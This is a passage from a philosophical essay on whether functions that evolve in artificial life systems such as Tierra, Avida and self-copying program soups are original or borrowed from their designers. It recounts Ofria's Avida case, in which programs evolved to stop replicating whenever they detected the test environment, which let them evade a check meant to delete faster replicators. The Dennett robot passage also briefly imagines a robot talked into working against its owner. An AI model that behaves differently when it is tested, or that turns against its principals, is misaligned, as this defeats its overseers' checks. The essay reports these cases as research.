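García-Valdecasas and Deacon deny that past selection gives a trait its function. Two of their objections apply mainly to what they call "bare" versions of the selected-effects account, which require only that a trait's ancestors had the same effect and passed the trait on. Hearts inherit their red colour as reliably as their ability to pump, so on a bare version the colour would have a function too. Impacted wisdom teeth would also be as functional as healthy ones, and the useless instruction that spread with EQU would have a function. These are good objections to the bare versions, but premise (2) requires that a trait exist because of what it did, which already excludes the red colour and the useless instruction.

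They also argue that a trait has to help its bearer before selection can retain it, so it may be more natural to say that the help makes the trait functional and selection only confirms this. They point out that selection eliminates many useful traits because a rival has something better. In Avida, for instance, a program that has just evolved OR might disappear because its neighbour has just evolved EQU. On the selected-effects account, the lost program's OR code would never have had the function of performing OR.

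Defenders of the view that functions depend on selection can agree that this code was useful without having been selected. On their view, though, failing to perform the OR operation would not have been a malfunction, because the code had no history of selection for performing it. Someone who defines functions by present benefit needs another way to explain why a broken part still has a function.

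García-Valdecasas and Deacon direct their remaining objections at every version of the account. They argue that natural selection is a passive filter that does no physical work. Organisms do the work of staying alive and reproducing despite their constant tendency to break down, so a theory that defines functions by selection leaves out the work that makes selection possible. They also think such a theory leads to a regress. Selection could favour hearts only because hearts already worked, and if that earlier working was a function only because of still earlier selection, the explanation has no starting point.

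It is correct that selection does no work, but premise (2) does not imply that it does. Parasites multiplied because their calls led to hosts' copying loops, which then copied the parasites. The statement that selection favoured the calls summarises many such events and compares them with what happened to parasites whose calls failed. Reaching a host's code was both an effect of each earlier call and a cause of the later ones.

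The EQU case answers the regress. The account requires that earlier code performed EQU, not that it already had the function of doing so. The explanation starts with the first program to perform EQU, whose code did not yet have that function. Its descendants' code acquired the function because the first program's EQU code had helped it multiply.

García-Valdecasas and Deacon propose defining a function by the work that an organism does from moment to moment to maintain and reproduce itself. They compare this to a projectile's velocity at an instant, which has a size and a direction. One example is the metabolic work that keeps a mammal warm, measured against the heat the mammal loses. Under this definition, all the programs in Tierra and Avida would probably lack functions, because the computer's power supply provides the energy that keeps their bits in place. García-Valdecasas and Deacon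 would also have to explain why a stopped heart, which does no work, still has the function of pumping. They think their approach can handle malfunction but leave a fuller defence to later work.

### How the past can matter now

A related objection is that what a trait is for now should depend on what it does now. William Harvey discovered the function of the heart two centuries before Darwin, so he can't have been thinking about natural selection. Millikan replies that she is not describing what people have in mind when they speak of functions. Her definition is like the chemist's definition of water as H₂O, which is true of the water people drank before anyone knew chemistry. Similarly, a programmer who had never heard of evolution could look at the unrolled loop and correctly conclude that it is for copying.

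Millikan also argues that history is implicit in descriptions of what a trait does now. A mouse is disposed to run from cats, but not underwater or at a thousand degrees, so the description must mean that it runs from them "under normal conditions". These can't just be the conditions mice are usually in, because then throwing nearly all mice into outer space would change what is normal for the rest. Millikan thinks they must be something like the conditions in which the disposition helped earlier mice survive.

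The parasite's call raises the same problem. The call usually fails when most of the hosts have died. But a nearby host is still part of the call's normal conditions, because earlier calls got parasites copied only when a host was nearby.

Critics also object that a function which depends on the past has no effect on what happens now. This is true in a sense, since the processor would execute the same EQU code in the same way whatever its history. Neander grants that selected functions lack this causal power, but argues that they can still play an important part in explaining how bodies and brains operate. In Avida, a researcher who knows that selection favoured some code for performing EQU knows which of its effects to trace and what would count as a breakdown.

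*Functional Analysis and Proper Functions* (Griffiths 1993) connects the selected-effects account with Cummins's method of analysing a system into parts. A researcher can use this method to explain how ancestral programs multiplied and what each part contributed. History then determines which system and which capacity to analyse, a choice that Cummins left to the investigator. Kingsbury (2023) thinks objections to the selected-effects account mischaracterise its aims and assumptions. This seems true of the objection that a function has no effects of its own, since the account is meant to explain why a trait is there and what would count as the trait failing.

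Searle's dilemma is harder to dismiss. He argues that a definition of function either mentions only causes or brings in our values. Defenders can answer that history provides a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's values. A program's EQU code either does what made its ancestors' code spread or fails to, even if nobody cares about EQU or the program.

Searle could still ask why falling short of this standard should count as failure rather than as just doing something different. The first parasite's call also stopped doing what had preserved it in the parasite's ancestors, yet thousands of parasites descended from that first one. The standard therefore determines what a trait is for and whether the trait still does it, but not whether anything has gone wrong for the program. Biologists apply the same standard when they call a stopped heart defective, if they mean only that it no longer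 does what hearts were selected for. Anyone who accepts the standard for hearts needs a further reason to reject it for EQU.

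## Whether the experimenter's rewards make the functions borrowed

The function of EQU code might be borrowed because Lenski and colleagues wrote the table of rewards that made performing EQU worthwhile, whereas nobody decided that pumping blood would help animals survive. Even if the function doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the code now, it could still come from the purposes of the people who wrote the table. If it does, the function is borrowed and premise (4) is false of EQU.

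### Imposed and endogenous selection

Bedau and Packard call adaptation extrinsic when it has an explicitly specified goal, as it typically does in machine learning, and intrinsic when it has none. Intrinsic adaptation is not the same as intrinsic function, so clearer terms are *imposed selection*, which follows a criterion set by an experimenter, and *endogenous selection*, which arises when organisms compete for limited resources and nobody has stated a target. Taylor draws a similar distinction in *Creativity in Evolution* and points out that under endogenous selection, an organism's fitness depends on the rest of the population, so its fitness changes as other organisms are born and die.

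An ordinary genetic algorithm is a clear case of imposed selection. Engineers use it to search for good designs. Each string of symbols in the computer represents a candidate design. The computer scores each design with a fitness function the engineers wrote, then copies the strings with the best scores, with occasional changes. The strings do not copy themselves or affect one another.

In some systems, two evolving populations test each other. Taylor describes one in which Hillis evolved programs for sorting lists of numbers alongside the lists used to test them. Hillis rewarded programs for sorting the lists correctly and lists for making the programs fail, so each population's task became harder as the other improved. Taylor still counts this as imposed selection, because Hillis had decided what counted as success for each population.

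Tierra, which has no list of rewards, is at the other end of the scale. Taylor puts Avida in the same group, which is right when Avida runs without a reward table. A program can then leave more descendants only by copying itself faster or more reliably.

The experimenter's reward table moves Avida towards imposed selection, but not all the way to a genetic algorithm, in which a routine ranks the programs and copies the best. In Avida, a program that performs EQU runs faster, but it still has to copy itself into a nearby cell before a neighbour's offspring replaces it.

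Experimenters can add rewards to Tierra as well. In *Learning and complexity in genetic auto-adaptive systems*, Adami (1995) describes runs in which he gave programs numbers to read and adjusted their processor time according to what they did with the numbers. A program lost the time needed to run 50 instructions if it lacked the instructions for reading two numbers and writing one. It gained time for 40 instructions by writing a number it had read, and for 100 by writing the sum of two.

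In one run, the most common programs had unrolled their copying loops by the time the population had executed about 80 million instructions. This roughly doubled their fitness, and further unrolling followed at about 185 million. Programs that met the requirement for reading and writing became dominant only at about 290 million, and programs that could add became dominant at about 453 million. Unrolling spread even though the experimenter gave no bonus for it, because programs that copy themselves faster leave more copies.

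Imposed and endogenous selection can therefore favour different parts of the same program's code. If rewards make functions borrowed, they may do so for only some of a program's traits.

### Popa's argument

Popa (2020), in *Artificial Life and ‘Nature’s Purposes’*, argues that the goals of artificial organisms are really the goals of researchers. Her subject is behavioural autonomy, by which she means a system's ability to act on goals and perhaps to set its own. She argues against the assumption, common among artificial life researchers, that artificial agents and animals differ in this respect only by degree.

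- (i) If the difference is only one of degree, similar kinds of explanation should be available for the behaviour of both.
- (ii) Evolutionary history explains the functions of traits and behaviour in organisms. It cannot do this for artificial life, which has no evolutionary history.
- (iii) The difference is therefore not only one of degree.

Popa concludes that the research programme supplies the goals of artificial organisms, since evolution does not, and that the organisms' autonomy works as an extension of human agency.

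Her main case is the xenobot, a small living machine made from the cells of frog embryos. Kriegman and colleagues, who reported the first xenobots in 2020, used an evolutionary algorithm to find designs for tasks such as moving and transporting objects. They then shaped the cells by hand to match the designs. These xenobots could not reproduce. The researchers hoped that others would use the method to make machines that deliver drugs or help clean up the environment.

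Step (ii) fits the xenobots fairly well, since none of them had a xenobot parent, but it leaves out the history of their designs, which had competed with other designs inside the computer. Step (ii) does not fit Tierra or Avida. EQU code lasted in Avida because programs that lost it reproduced more slowly, which is the kind of explanation Popa says is unavailable.

She considers a programmer who writes a criterion for keeping some virtual entities and discarding others. In her view, the survivors are there because they match the criterion, not because they belong to a type that persisted through some effect of the trait. At most, she says, the programmer has simulated an environment in which the trait matters.

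In Avida, however, both explanations are true. The table rewards a certain output, and a program has its EQU code because the same code produced that output in its ancestors. The output helped the code persist by matching the criterion. Tierra's parasites are an even harder case for Popa, because Ray wrote no criterion for them to match.

Popa also says that even if artificial organisms could reproduce, they might not gain functions of the kind that natural selection produces, because the process might amount to selective breeding. This describes Tierra poorly, because breeders choose which animals will mate, usually with some trait in mind, whereas Ray did not choose which programs would copy themselves. But it fits Avida with its reward table reasonably well, so it matters what selective breeding does to functions.

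### Cows, wheat and human intentions

According to Kingma, selection by humans is natural selection. She argues that the milk of the Holstein, a high-yielding breed of dairy cow, now has the function of getting people to protect the cow and help her reproduce, much as flowers spend energy on nectar that attracts bees and aphids feed the ants that protect them. Someone might object that the Holstein's yield is functional only from an engineering point of view, especially since a vet once told Kingma that the breed "is bred to the brink of physiological collapse". Kingma replies that Holsteins have been extraordinarily successful in evolutionary terms because they have enlisted human help.

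Kingma thinks that anyone who calls the bees' influence natural and the farmers' artificial places humans outside nature. One could equally say that cows domesticated people, since dairying favoured adults who could digest milk. Her opponents include Holm and Basl, who deny that selection by humans is natural selection and conclude that it cannot produce biological functions.

Popa accepts that breeding involves biological functions, but says they are not the traits' proper functions, because people have modified or co-opted them for their own interests. She also rejects the reverse account, in which cows shaped human traits. Farmers had intentions when they bred cows, but nobody explains why adult humans can digest milk by what cows intended.

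This asymmetry is real, and it matters for whether the selected function of the Holstein's high yield is original, but it does not show that the yield lacks such a function. Kingma's argument does not settle whether the function is original, because even if farmers are part of nature, a cow's traits can still borrow their functions from the farmers' purposes.

Kingma and Popa also attribute different functions to the milk. Kingma says it is for getting the farmers' help, but the farmers bred cows for milk to drink or sell, not so that the cows could get their help. Both descriptions capture part of the same history, in which high yields pleased farmers, who then bred more high-yielding cows.

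Human selection can also occur without any such intention. Kingma's example is wheat, whose husk keeps the seeds together for harvesting, whereas other grasses scatter their seeds to the wind. Early harvesters could have produced this trait by accident, because they gathered and sowed only the grain that had not already fallen. If so, Popa's point about intentions does not apply to the change, even though people caused it.

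A function is therefore borrowed only if somebody wants the trait's effect and selection favours the trait because they want it, so human involvement alone is not enough. The Holstein's milk yield meets both conditions, while the husk may meet neither.

### Direct and derived proper functions

Millikan describes functions that come from intentions more precisely, by distinguishing *direct* from *derived* proper functions. According to Goldraij (2024), in *The nature of proper functions in the products of synthetic biology*, a thing's direct proper function comes from its own history of copying and selection, while a derived one comes from the function of whatever produced the thing. Human intentions have the direct function of getting themselves carried out, because the capacity to form them spread through people's acting on them. When somebody makes a new kind of device to carry out an intention,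 the device derives its function from that intention.

Goldraij argues that one part can have both a direct and a derived function. His main example is a bacterium with a genome that researchers synthesised from the digital record of a natural one. Each gene has a direct function because it counts as a copy of genes that evolved by natural selection. The researchers also intended each gene to do what the natural gene does, which gives it a derived function that matches the direct one.

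He also discusses directed evolution, which is closer to Avida. Researchers mutate a gene, test the variants, keep those that work best and repeat the process. Goldraij says that the new functions derive from the researchers' intentions, while the gene keeps direct functions from its natural history. This seems incomplete, because after several rounds the researchers have kept and copied earlier versions of the gene because of its new ability. The new function should therefore be direct as well.

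Millikan's treatment of artefacts supports this. She holds that household screwdrivers have direct functions because people know what screwdrivers do and keep reproducing them for that reason. By the same standard, EQU code has the direct function of performing EQU. If the reward table reflects an intention that programs perform EQU, the code may also have performing EQU as a derived function.

The screwdriver also shows that a direct function need not be an original one. However many times manufacturers have copied the design, screwdrivers are for turning screws because people want screws turned. A history of copying and selection is therefore not enough for premise (4), because it also matters whether that history depended on someone wanting the effect.

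Lenski and colleagues wanted to learn how complex abilities evolve, and even the populations that failed to evolve EQU helped them do so. Nobody had any use for the strings of bits that the programs put out, unlike the milk that farmers sell. If an experimental population has a derived function, it is to provide evidence, and a population can do that whether or not its programs perform EQU.

The researchers' purposes still influenced the selection of EQU code, since they decided that programs would benefit from performing EQU. But the code's function is less fully borrowed than the cow's, because the farmers wanted the milk itself.

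### When selection produces what nobody wanted

Experimenters often get something other than what they hoped for, which makes it easier to separate their purposes from the effects of selection. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects such cases from the researchers involved. In one, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of jointed blocks and scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would walk or slither, but they evolved to be tall and rigid and reached high speeds by falling over.

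On the selected-effects account, the tall bodies were for producing speed when they fell. Sims did not want them to fall, but he did ask for speed, so their function still depends heavily on his criterion. It would be strange to say that the bodies had the derived function of walking because he had hoped they would walk. Goldraij rules this out by counting a designer's intention only if it draws on relevant knowledge and the result reflects it to some degree. He imposes this condition in reply to Holm's objection that, if designers' intentions were enough, a piece of cardboard could have the function of turning carbon dioxide into methane.

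Another case, from Avida, is harder to trace to the experimenter's purposes. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, was studying how programs cope with high mutation rates. He wanted to separate their robustness to mutations from the faster replication they gained by performing rewarded tasks. So he tried to prevent the programs from evolving to replicate any faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and ran the mutant alone in a test environment. If the mutant replicated faster there than its parent, the system deleted it.

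Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that he had been using the same inputs in every test. Programs had evolved that stopped replicating when they received those inputs, so they seemed not to replicate in the test. The system let them through, and in the main population they replicated faster than their ancestors. Lehman and colleagues compare this to playing dead in front of a predator.

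Ofria then drew the test's inputs from the same random distribution used in the main population. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because programs evolved that used the randomness to perform the rewarded tasks only some of the time. A program that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and it could benefit from the task afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and removing, during the run, any program that would have replicated faster than its ancestor.

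The code that halted replication in the original test seems to have had the function of getting programs past that test. Halting would not by itself have made a program faster in the main population, but if a descendant gained a mutation that did speed up replication, halting would have kept the test from deleting that descendant. The halting code then spread along with the improvement, but it was not a hitchhiker, because the improvement would have disappeared without it.

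This is a researcher's recollection, without a traced lineage like the one for EQU, so the order of events is partly guesswork. But the problem became less severe when Ofria changed the inputs, which is good evidence that the halting code had depended on the original ones.

It is hard to see how this function could be borrowed from Ofria. He caused the selection, since halting would have been useless without his test. But he ran the test to keep replication from speeding up, and halting was favoured because it let replication speed up anyway. Similarly, people who weeded rice fields by hand left behind the weeds that looked most like rice. They caused the resemblance, but it served no purpose of theirs. In Millikan's terms, the halting code has only a direct function, since a derived one would require somebody to have intended that the programs halt.

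The programs replicated faster by performing tasks that Avida rewarded, so the halting code helped them collect rewards that people had set up. But in this experiment Ofria was trying to cancel the advantage that the rewards gave, and the halting code preserved it against his wishes.

It also does not follow that the programs had purposes of their own, because a function can be original without any purpose behind it.

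### The rewarded end and the unrewarded means

Most traits in Avida neither defeat the experimenter's purposes nor simply carry them out. For example, an instruction might store the result of the first NAND step until a later step needs it. The stored result allows the program to perform EQU, which brings extra processor time, and the extra time leads to more copies of the program, including the instruction. The reward table specifies only that performing EQU brings extra time.

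The case for calling a function borrowed is strongest for EQU. Lenski and colleagues chose to reward it, and code that performed it spread because of the reward. With a different table of rewards, a different ability would have spread. Adami makes the same point about his own experiments with addition. Once his programs could write out the numbers they had read, some also subtracted one number from another, added three together or subtracted 4. His bonus favoured the ones that happened to add two numbers, and he remarks that he could have rewarded a completely different task.

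Depending on its surroundings in this way is not enough to make a function borrowed. Flowers would also have evolved differently if different insects had visited them. EQU differs in that people chose the reward to influence what evolved.

The experimenters chose which tasks to reward, but they did not plan how the programs would perform them. In the experiment by Lenski and colleagues, the code for EQU differed from one population to another. Adami's programs also evolved very different ways of adding, some of which he calls "genuinely insane". Nobody intended a program to store an intermediate result in a particular register, because nobody knew its method would require this.

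The critic can reply that the means are borrowed because they serve a borrowed end. A farmer who breeds for milk may never think about the blood vessels that supply the udder, but the extra vessels are there because they help to produce the milk he wants. This is a fair point about the stored result, which was useful only because it contributed to rewarded operations. The researchers' purposes help to explain why storing it was useful, though not why the program stored it in that way. The case for calling the means borrowed is therefore weaker than the case for EQU, but it still has some force.

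The objection about rewards doesn't apply to traits that would have been useful without the reward table. A few of the instructions that EQU depended on were also necessary for replication, and they would keep that function if the researchers deleted every reward. The unrolled loops in Adami's runs helped programs copy themselves long before programs that could add became common. In Ray's Tierra, the parasite's call never depended on a reward for any task. Anyone who thinks these functions are borrowed too has to argue that they are borrowed from the design of the machine or from the program that somebody wrote to start the run.

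## Whether a designed machine and a written ancestor make the functions borrowed

Ray offered Tierra's programs no rewards for performing tasks. But he designed the machine they run on, including its rules for copying and death, and wrote the program from which all the others in a run descend. A critic can therefore attack premise (4) in two ways, by saying that any function arising inside a designed machine belongs to the machine's designer, or that evolved programs inherit their purposes from the ancestor, which got them from its author. These objections need separate answers because a designed machine can run without a written ancestor.

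### Lakes, planets and universes

The objection to the machine relies on the principle that whatever arises in a designed medium has only derived functions. The example of a reservoir casts doubt on this principle. Suppose engineers dam a river to supply a town with water, and over many generations the fish behind the dam evolve deeper bodies that help them turn quickly in still water. The engineers made the lake, and the fish would not have evolved these bodies without it. But the deeper bodies are for turning, not for supplying the town with water, which was the engineers' only aim.

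The critic could reply that the engineers made only the fish's surroundings, whereas Ray also made the first organism. Suppose instead that engineers build microbes from simple chemicals and send them to a lifeless planet, where a billion years later some of their descendants have eyes. The engineers wanted to start life but never thought of eyes, so they can't have given the eyes the function of seeing.

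This planet still obeys ordinary physics, while Ray chose Tierra's laws, including the rule that the program at the top of a queue must die. To remove that difference, suppose a creator chose the laws of our own universe. According to the principle, hearts would then have only derived functions. Some religious believers would accept this, because they think the creator wanted hearts to exist. But the principle also applies to a creator who set the universe going and took no interest in what followed. That creator would have had no purpose for hearts from which their function could be derived.

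A critic who says that functions are borrowed in Tierra, but not on the planet or in the universe, needs a different principle. The critic could point out, for example, that Tierra's rules cover copying and death, while the laws of physics cover neither. Ray did prepare for replication more directly than a creator who only fixed the strength of gravity. But the engineers who built the microbes prepared for it just as directly, since they had to make the machinery that copies genes. A part supplied for one purpose can also acquire another. Birds sometimes weave string into their nests, where it works because its manufacturer made it strong, though the manufacturer never intended it to hold nests together.

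Ray's power to switch Tierra off whenever he liked doesn't make its organisms' functions borrowed either. If the engineers lit their planet with a giant mirror, they could darken it whenever they liked, but the animals' eyes would still be for seeing.

The principle that applied to rewards is easier to defend. It holds that a function is borrowed only if selection favours a trait because somebody wants its effect. Some functions in Tierra may still be borrowed by this standard. The reaper moves programs closer to death when they make errors, so code that spread by avoiding errors would owe part of its success to a penalty Ray chose. The same objection applies if an experimenter gives all programs equally long turns in order to favour short ones, and shortness evolves.

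The function of the parasite's call is not borrowed from Ray's purposes. He allowed programs to run each other's code, but not so that parasites could get themselves copied. He did hope for diversity, and parasites added to it, but selection would have favoured the call just as strongly if he had hoped for a uniform population.

### Dennett's robot

Dennett's essay "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" challenged the view, held by many philosophers, that an artefact can have only the purposes people give it. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalls being "dumfounded" that philosophers dismissed or ignored one of the essay's main suggestions, that we are survival machines for our genes. The essay is mostly about what thoughts and signs mean, but Dennett draws the same conclusion about what things are for.

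He asks readers to imagine that they want to see the year 2401 and can live that long only by hibernating in a capsule. They can't count on their descendants to look after the capsule, so they build a robot to carry it around. The robot has to find energy, escape danger, and compete or cooperate with other robots on similar missions. Since the sleeper can't give it instructions, it has to make its own plans. Some of these might take a century, and some might even work against the sleeper, perhaps because another robot has talked the sleeper's robot into a different mission.

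Dennett opposes the view that all the robot's purposes derive from the sleeper's, however independently the robot acts. He argues that if they do, our purposes likewise derive from natural selection. Our bodies exist because bodies like them preserved genes, even though we have since acquired aims that do nothing for our genes. Selection has no foresight and represents nothing, so the chain of derivation ends in a process without a mind.

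If Dennett is right, Tierra's programs don't lack any kind of purpose that animals have, because nothing has original purposes except perhaps natural selection itself, and selection happens in Tierra too.

Dennett lists Searle, Jerry Fodor, Fred Dretske and Saul Kripke among the philosophers who disagree with him. They hold that human thoughts have a meaning of their own, and that people's use of an artefact can't give its states such meaning. Kripke was sympathetic to the idea that people know directly what they mean by "plus", without forming a hypothesis about it. This direct knowledge may show something about thoughts, but it can't show that hearts have original functions, because hearts have no such knowledge.

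Defenders of original purposes have a better reply, based on a difference that Dennett himself points out. Somebody designed the robot with a purpose in mind, whereas natural selection is an agent only figuratively and has no purposes. The robot's purposes are therefore derived and ours are not, and hearts can have original functions. This seems right, but it doesn't help the critic of Tierra, because selection produced the parasite's call without a purpose, just as it produced the heart.

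Dretske conceded to Dennett that people could build an artefact that acquired original meaning, though it would have none when first built. The functions its engineers had planned would only be assigned ones, but its internal states might gain functions of their own as it learned from its surroundings. Dennett rejects this account of meaning, partly because any line between the period of learning and the period after it would be arbitrary. He adds that if learning could give original meaning to an individual, natural selection could give it to a species. Anyone who agrees with Dretske about learning therefore has little reason to deny original functions to a long line of evolved programs just because a person wrote the first one.

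### The ancestor's copying loop

The objection about the written ancestor is more plausible for the copying loop than for the parasite's call, because the loop still does what Ray wrote it to do. In the ancestor, the loop had the function of copying the program because Ray intended it to. In later programs, the loop exists because earlier loops copied the programs that contained them. At some point it must have gained a second function, which was also to copy the program but came from this history of copying instead of Ray's intention.

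One of Dennett's examples shows how something can gain a new function without changing. A device built in the United States to accept quarters in drinks machines is shipped to Panama, where it also accepts quarter-balboas, coins with the same weight, size and metal as quarters. If the local drinks company chose the device because it accepts these coins, Dennett says, detecting them is its function from the first coin onwards. If the device arrived by mistake, detecting them becomes its function only when someone notices that the device is useful and puts it to work. In both cases, the new function begins when somebody or something starts to select the device for its new effect.

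In Tierra this happens very early. At Tierra's usual mutation rates, roughly one birth in 12 to 31 has a copying error, so about 12 to 30 of the programs that first fill the soup will be born with a new error. Any whose copying loop no longer works will usually leave no offspring. As with EQU, the second function begins with the first offspring, unless a function requires selection between rivals. If it does, the second function begins when working loops start to outnumber broken ones because they work, quite possibly before the reaper has killed any programs.

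It is less clear whether the first function lapses. Suppose breeders develop a dog with webbed feet to fetch ducks from water, and some of the dogs escape to a marshy island. Good swimmers catch more fish there, so the webbing persists. After enough generations, the breeders' wishes no longer help explain why the dogs have webbed feet, and it would be odd to say the feet are still for fetching ducks. Ray's case is different because he wanted the ancestor's descendants to keep copying themselves. Their loops may therefore have both functions for as long as the run lasts.

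Premise (4) allows the first function to persist as long as the second doesn't depend on it. That condition is met, because if Ray had typed a working loop by accident, programs with working loops would still have multiplied and those with broken ones would still have died out.

The loop can also evolve a new function that comes from selection alone. In the hyper-parasites, the copying code captures the processor of any parasite that runs it. Ray meant the ancestor's loop to copy the program it belonged to, but he did not plan for it to capture a parasite's processor.

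Kingma complicates this account by arguing that even newly built organisms have a history of selection. She imagines bioengineers who follow a published method for making a simple cell that assembles itself. They add fluorescent molecules, and the cell works the first time. It has no parents, but it is a modified version of an earlier prototype, which other engineers developed through trial and error. Academic papers, computer code and people's memories have carried the information that genes would normally carry.

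Kingma uses seedless watermelons as a comparison. They cannot reproduce, so growers have to make each generation by crossing two kinds of plant that do have seeds. Seedlessness persists because people enjoyed earlier seedless melons and know how to make more. Kingma concludes that biological and engineering functions lie on a continuum. Her opponents would say that the new cell has only engineering functions, since it is not the offspring of a similar organism.

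Kingma's argument applies quite well to Ray's loop. Programmers had been writing loops that copy memory long before Tierra, and they kept reusing the idea because it worked, so the loop may already have had a selected function before the first run. But that history, like the screwdriver's, depended on people who wanted the effect. Her argument gives the loop a longer history, but its function is still just as borrowed. Only the history inside Tierra can make the function original, because loops persisted there whether or not anybody wanted copies.

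### Self-copying programs that nobody wrote

In the 1990s, researchers began to find self-copying programs in systems that had no written ancestor. Tyler (1996), in *Modelling of abiogenesis*, relays a New Scientist report about Andrew Pargellis of Bell Laboratories. Pargellis gave his system 1,000 slots of memory, put random instructions in 700 and left the rest empty. He said that artificial life forms emerged spontaneously.

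Pargellis's system, Amoeba, resembles Tierra. *Spontaneous Generation and Colony Formation in the Amoeba World* (2000) describes a later version with 32 kinds of instruction, in which a random program was supposed to need nine essential instructions to copy itself. But colonies arose in which some programs had only seven, because neighbours shared their instruction pointers. If each essential instruction had to be in one particular place, a random program would be 1,024 (32 × 32) times as likely to have the right seven as the right nine.

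In *Self-Replicators Emerge from a Self-Organizing Prebiotic Computer World*, Greenbaum and Pargellis (2017) describe how self-copying programs arose in another version. Some instructions first became more common than others. Short sequences then spread through memory, and some of these combined into programs that could copy themselves.

Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, ran much larger experiments. Their soup usually contained 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, and two of those copied a byte from one place to another. In each round, or epoch, the system paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result as a single program and separated the halves. A program could overwrite itself or its partner. There were no rewards and no reaper, and the number of programs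 never changed.

To detect self-copying programs, the researchers compressed the contents of the soup, since a soup full of copies compresses far better than random bytes. They compared four kinds of run, with 1,000 runs of each:

| Start of the run | Conditions | Epochs | Runs in which copies took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random programs | Occasional mutations | 16,000 | About 40% |
| Random programs | Occasional mutations | 128 | 3 runs |
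| Random programs and one handwritten self-copier | Occasional mutations | 128 | 22% |
| Random programs | No mutations, fixed pattern of pairing | 16,000 | About 50% |

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used the runs in the second and third rows to test whether self-copiers were present at the start by luck. When they inserted one, it took over in about a fifth of the runs within 128 epochs. If random soups often contained one, self-copiers should have taken over in far more than three of the short runs. The last row shows that mutations were also unnecessary. They concluded that self-copying programs arose mostly because programs modified themselves and each other.

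Two of the same researchers later helped to challenge that conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a detector that could recognise a single self-copier before it spread. It ran a candidate program next to random bytes, ran the resulting copy next to new random bytes, and so on for five generations on several separate tapes. It then checked how many bytes had survived. Using this detector, they measured how many programs it took on average to find the first self-copier:

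| How the programs arose | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Interaction in the soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Interaction was therefore faster than completely random sampling, but much slower than sampling from a well-chosen mixture of bytes. Random mutation of existing programs also beat interaction when the researchers used the last mixture, even if each byte had only a 1 in 200 chance of mutating per step. Interaction was still necessary for self-copiers to spread. When the researchers stopped programs from building longer sequences out of already merged ones, self-copiers still appeared but did not take over the soup.

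Complexity Digest's *Blaise Agüera y Arcas* (2025) summarises a talk in which Agüera y Arcas said that digital life evolves when small replicators merge into bigger ones, and not through random mutation and selection as Darwinian theory usually presumes. The 2026 results weaken this claim because they suggest that merging isn't needed for the first self-copiers. How the first one arose matters little to the question about functions, provided that nobody wrote it and that later ones exist because earlier ones copied themselves.

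### Function and purpose without an author

In Nautilus' *In the Beginning, There Was Computation* (2024), Agüera y Arcas calls the code that emerges in the soup "obviously purposive", because researchers can work out what it does and an unlucky mutation can break it. He compares it to a kidney, which can fail even though nobody designed it. In an interview, Los Angeles Review of Books' *Is There Anything “Artificial” About Artificial Intelligence?*, he says that a rock broken in half becomes two rocks, not a broken rock, whereas half a kidney no longer works.

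These tests are too easy to pass. A natural stone arch stops spanning a gap when it breaks, but spanning the gap isn't its function. The first self-copier in a soup would also pass, even though its ability arose by chance and selection had not yet favoured it. Agüera y Arcas also counts phones and computers as purposive because people call them buggy, so his tests can't distinguish original purposes from borrowed ones. The history of the soup gives a better reason to think that the later programs have original functions. Their copying code exists because earlier code copied itself, and no author gave the first self-copier a purpose for them to inherit.

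The machine's designers are harder to rule out as a source of the functions. Mind Matters, a site run by the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, commented on an article adapted from Agüera y Arcas's 2025 book. It said that such computation still seems to need intelligent programmers at some point, and suggested that he was making a good case for the intelligent design of life.

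The machine's design does affect whether self-copying programs arise. Tesnar, in *Computational Evolution*, repeated the soup experiment and found them. He had earlier tried two other ways of running the paired programs and found none. In one, execution began at a random point. In the other, two instruction pointers took turns, one starting at the beginning of each program. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, and no self-copiers arose even after billions of executions. The shortest self-copier they could write by hand was 60 bytes long. They then devised a variant of the language that allowed one of 25 bytes, but still none arose.

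Designers can also supply more or less of the copying. Tierra and the soup both have instructions that copy. In the cellular automata of John von Neumann and Langton, according to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), the basic rule is comparatively simple and general, and the machinery of construction is in the arrangement of the replicator. Chou and Reggia (1997), in *Emergence of self-replicating structures in a cellular automata space*, reported replicating structures that emerged without the ready-made replicator that earlier automata had needed at the start.

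Functions in these systems therefore depend on design, as do those of the eyes on the engineers' planet, but this does not show that the functions are borrowed. The critic's stronger objection is that the researchers were looking for self-copying programs and tried out languages in which such programs might arise. Knierim and colleagues even added the value 64 to their mixture because it makes exact copying easier. The researchers' choices help to explain why there was a soup in which copying could begin, but not why programs that copied themselves replaced those that didn't.

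The objection is weaker still for traits the researchers were not looking for. In one experiment, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used a single tape of 65,536 bytes in place of separate programs, and the computer kept starting at random points on it. Self-copying programs emerged with a long stretch of non-working code in front of a short working part. Longer programs make fewer copies, but the researchers think this padding probably persisted because a program usually fails if the computer starts partway through its working part, and padding makes such a start less likely. If they are right, the padding's function is to protect the working code, and nobody wrote the padding, asked for it or wrote an ancestor that had it.

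## Whether the functions serve the program's own good

The padding in front of a self-copier's working code may well be there because it protects that code. Whether the protection is also good for the program, as claim (5) implies, depends on what could make a program better or worse off.

One old answer comes from the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790) that an organism's parts exist both for the sake of one another and by means of one another. The parts of a watch meet only the first condition. One wheel is there to turn another, but it doesn't make the other wheel, and the watch can't replace a missing one. The wheels serve the person who uses the watch. A tree, however, grows its own leaves, and the leaves keep the tree alive, so there is a sense in which they serve the tree itself.

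### The organisational account

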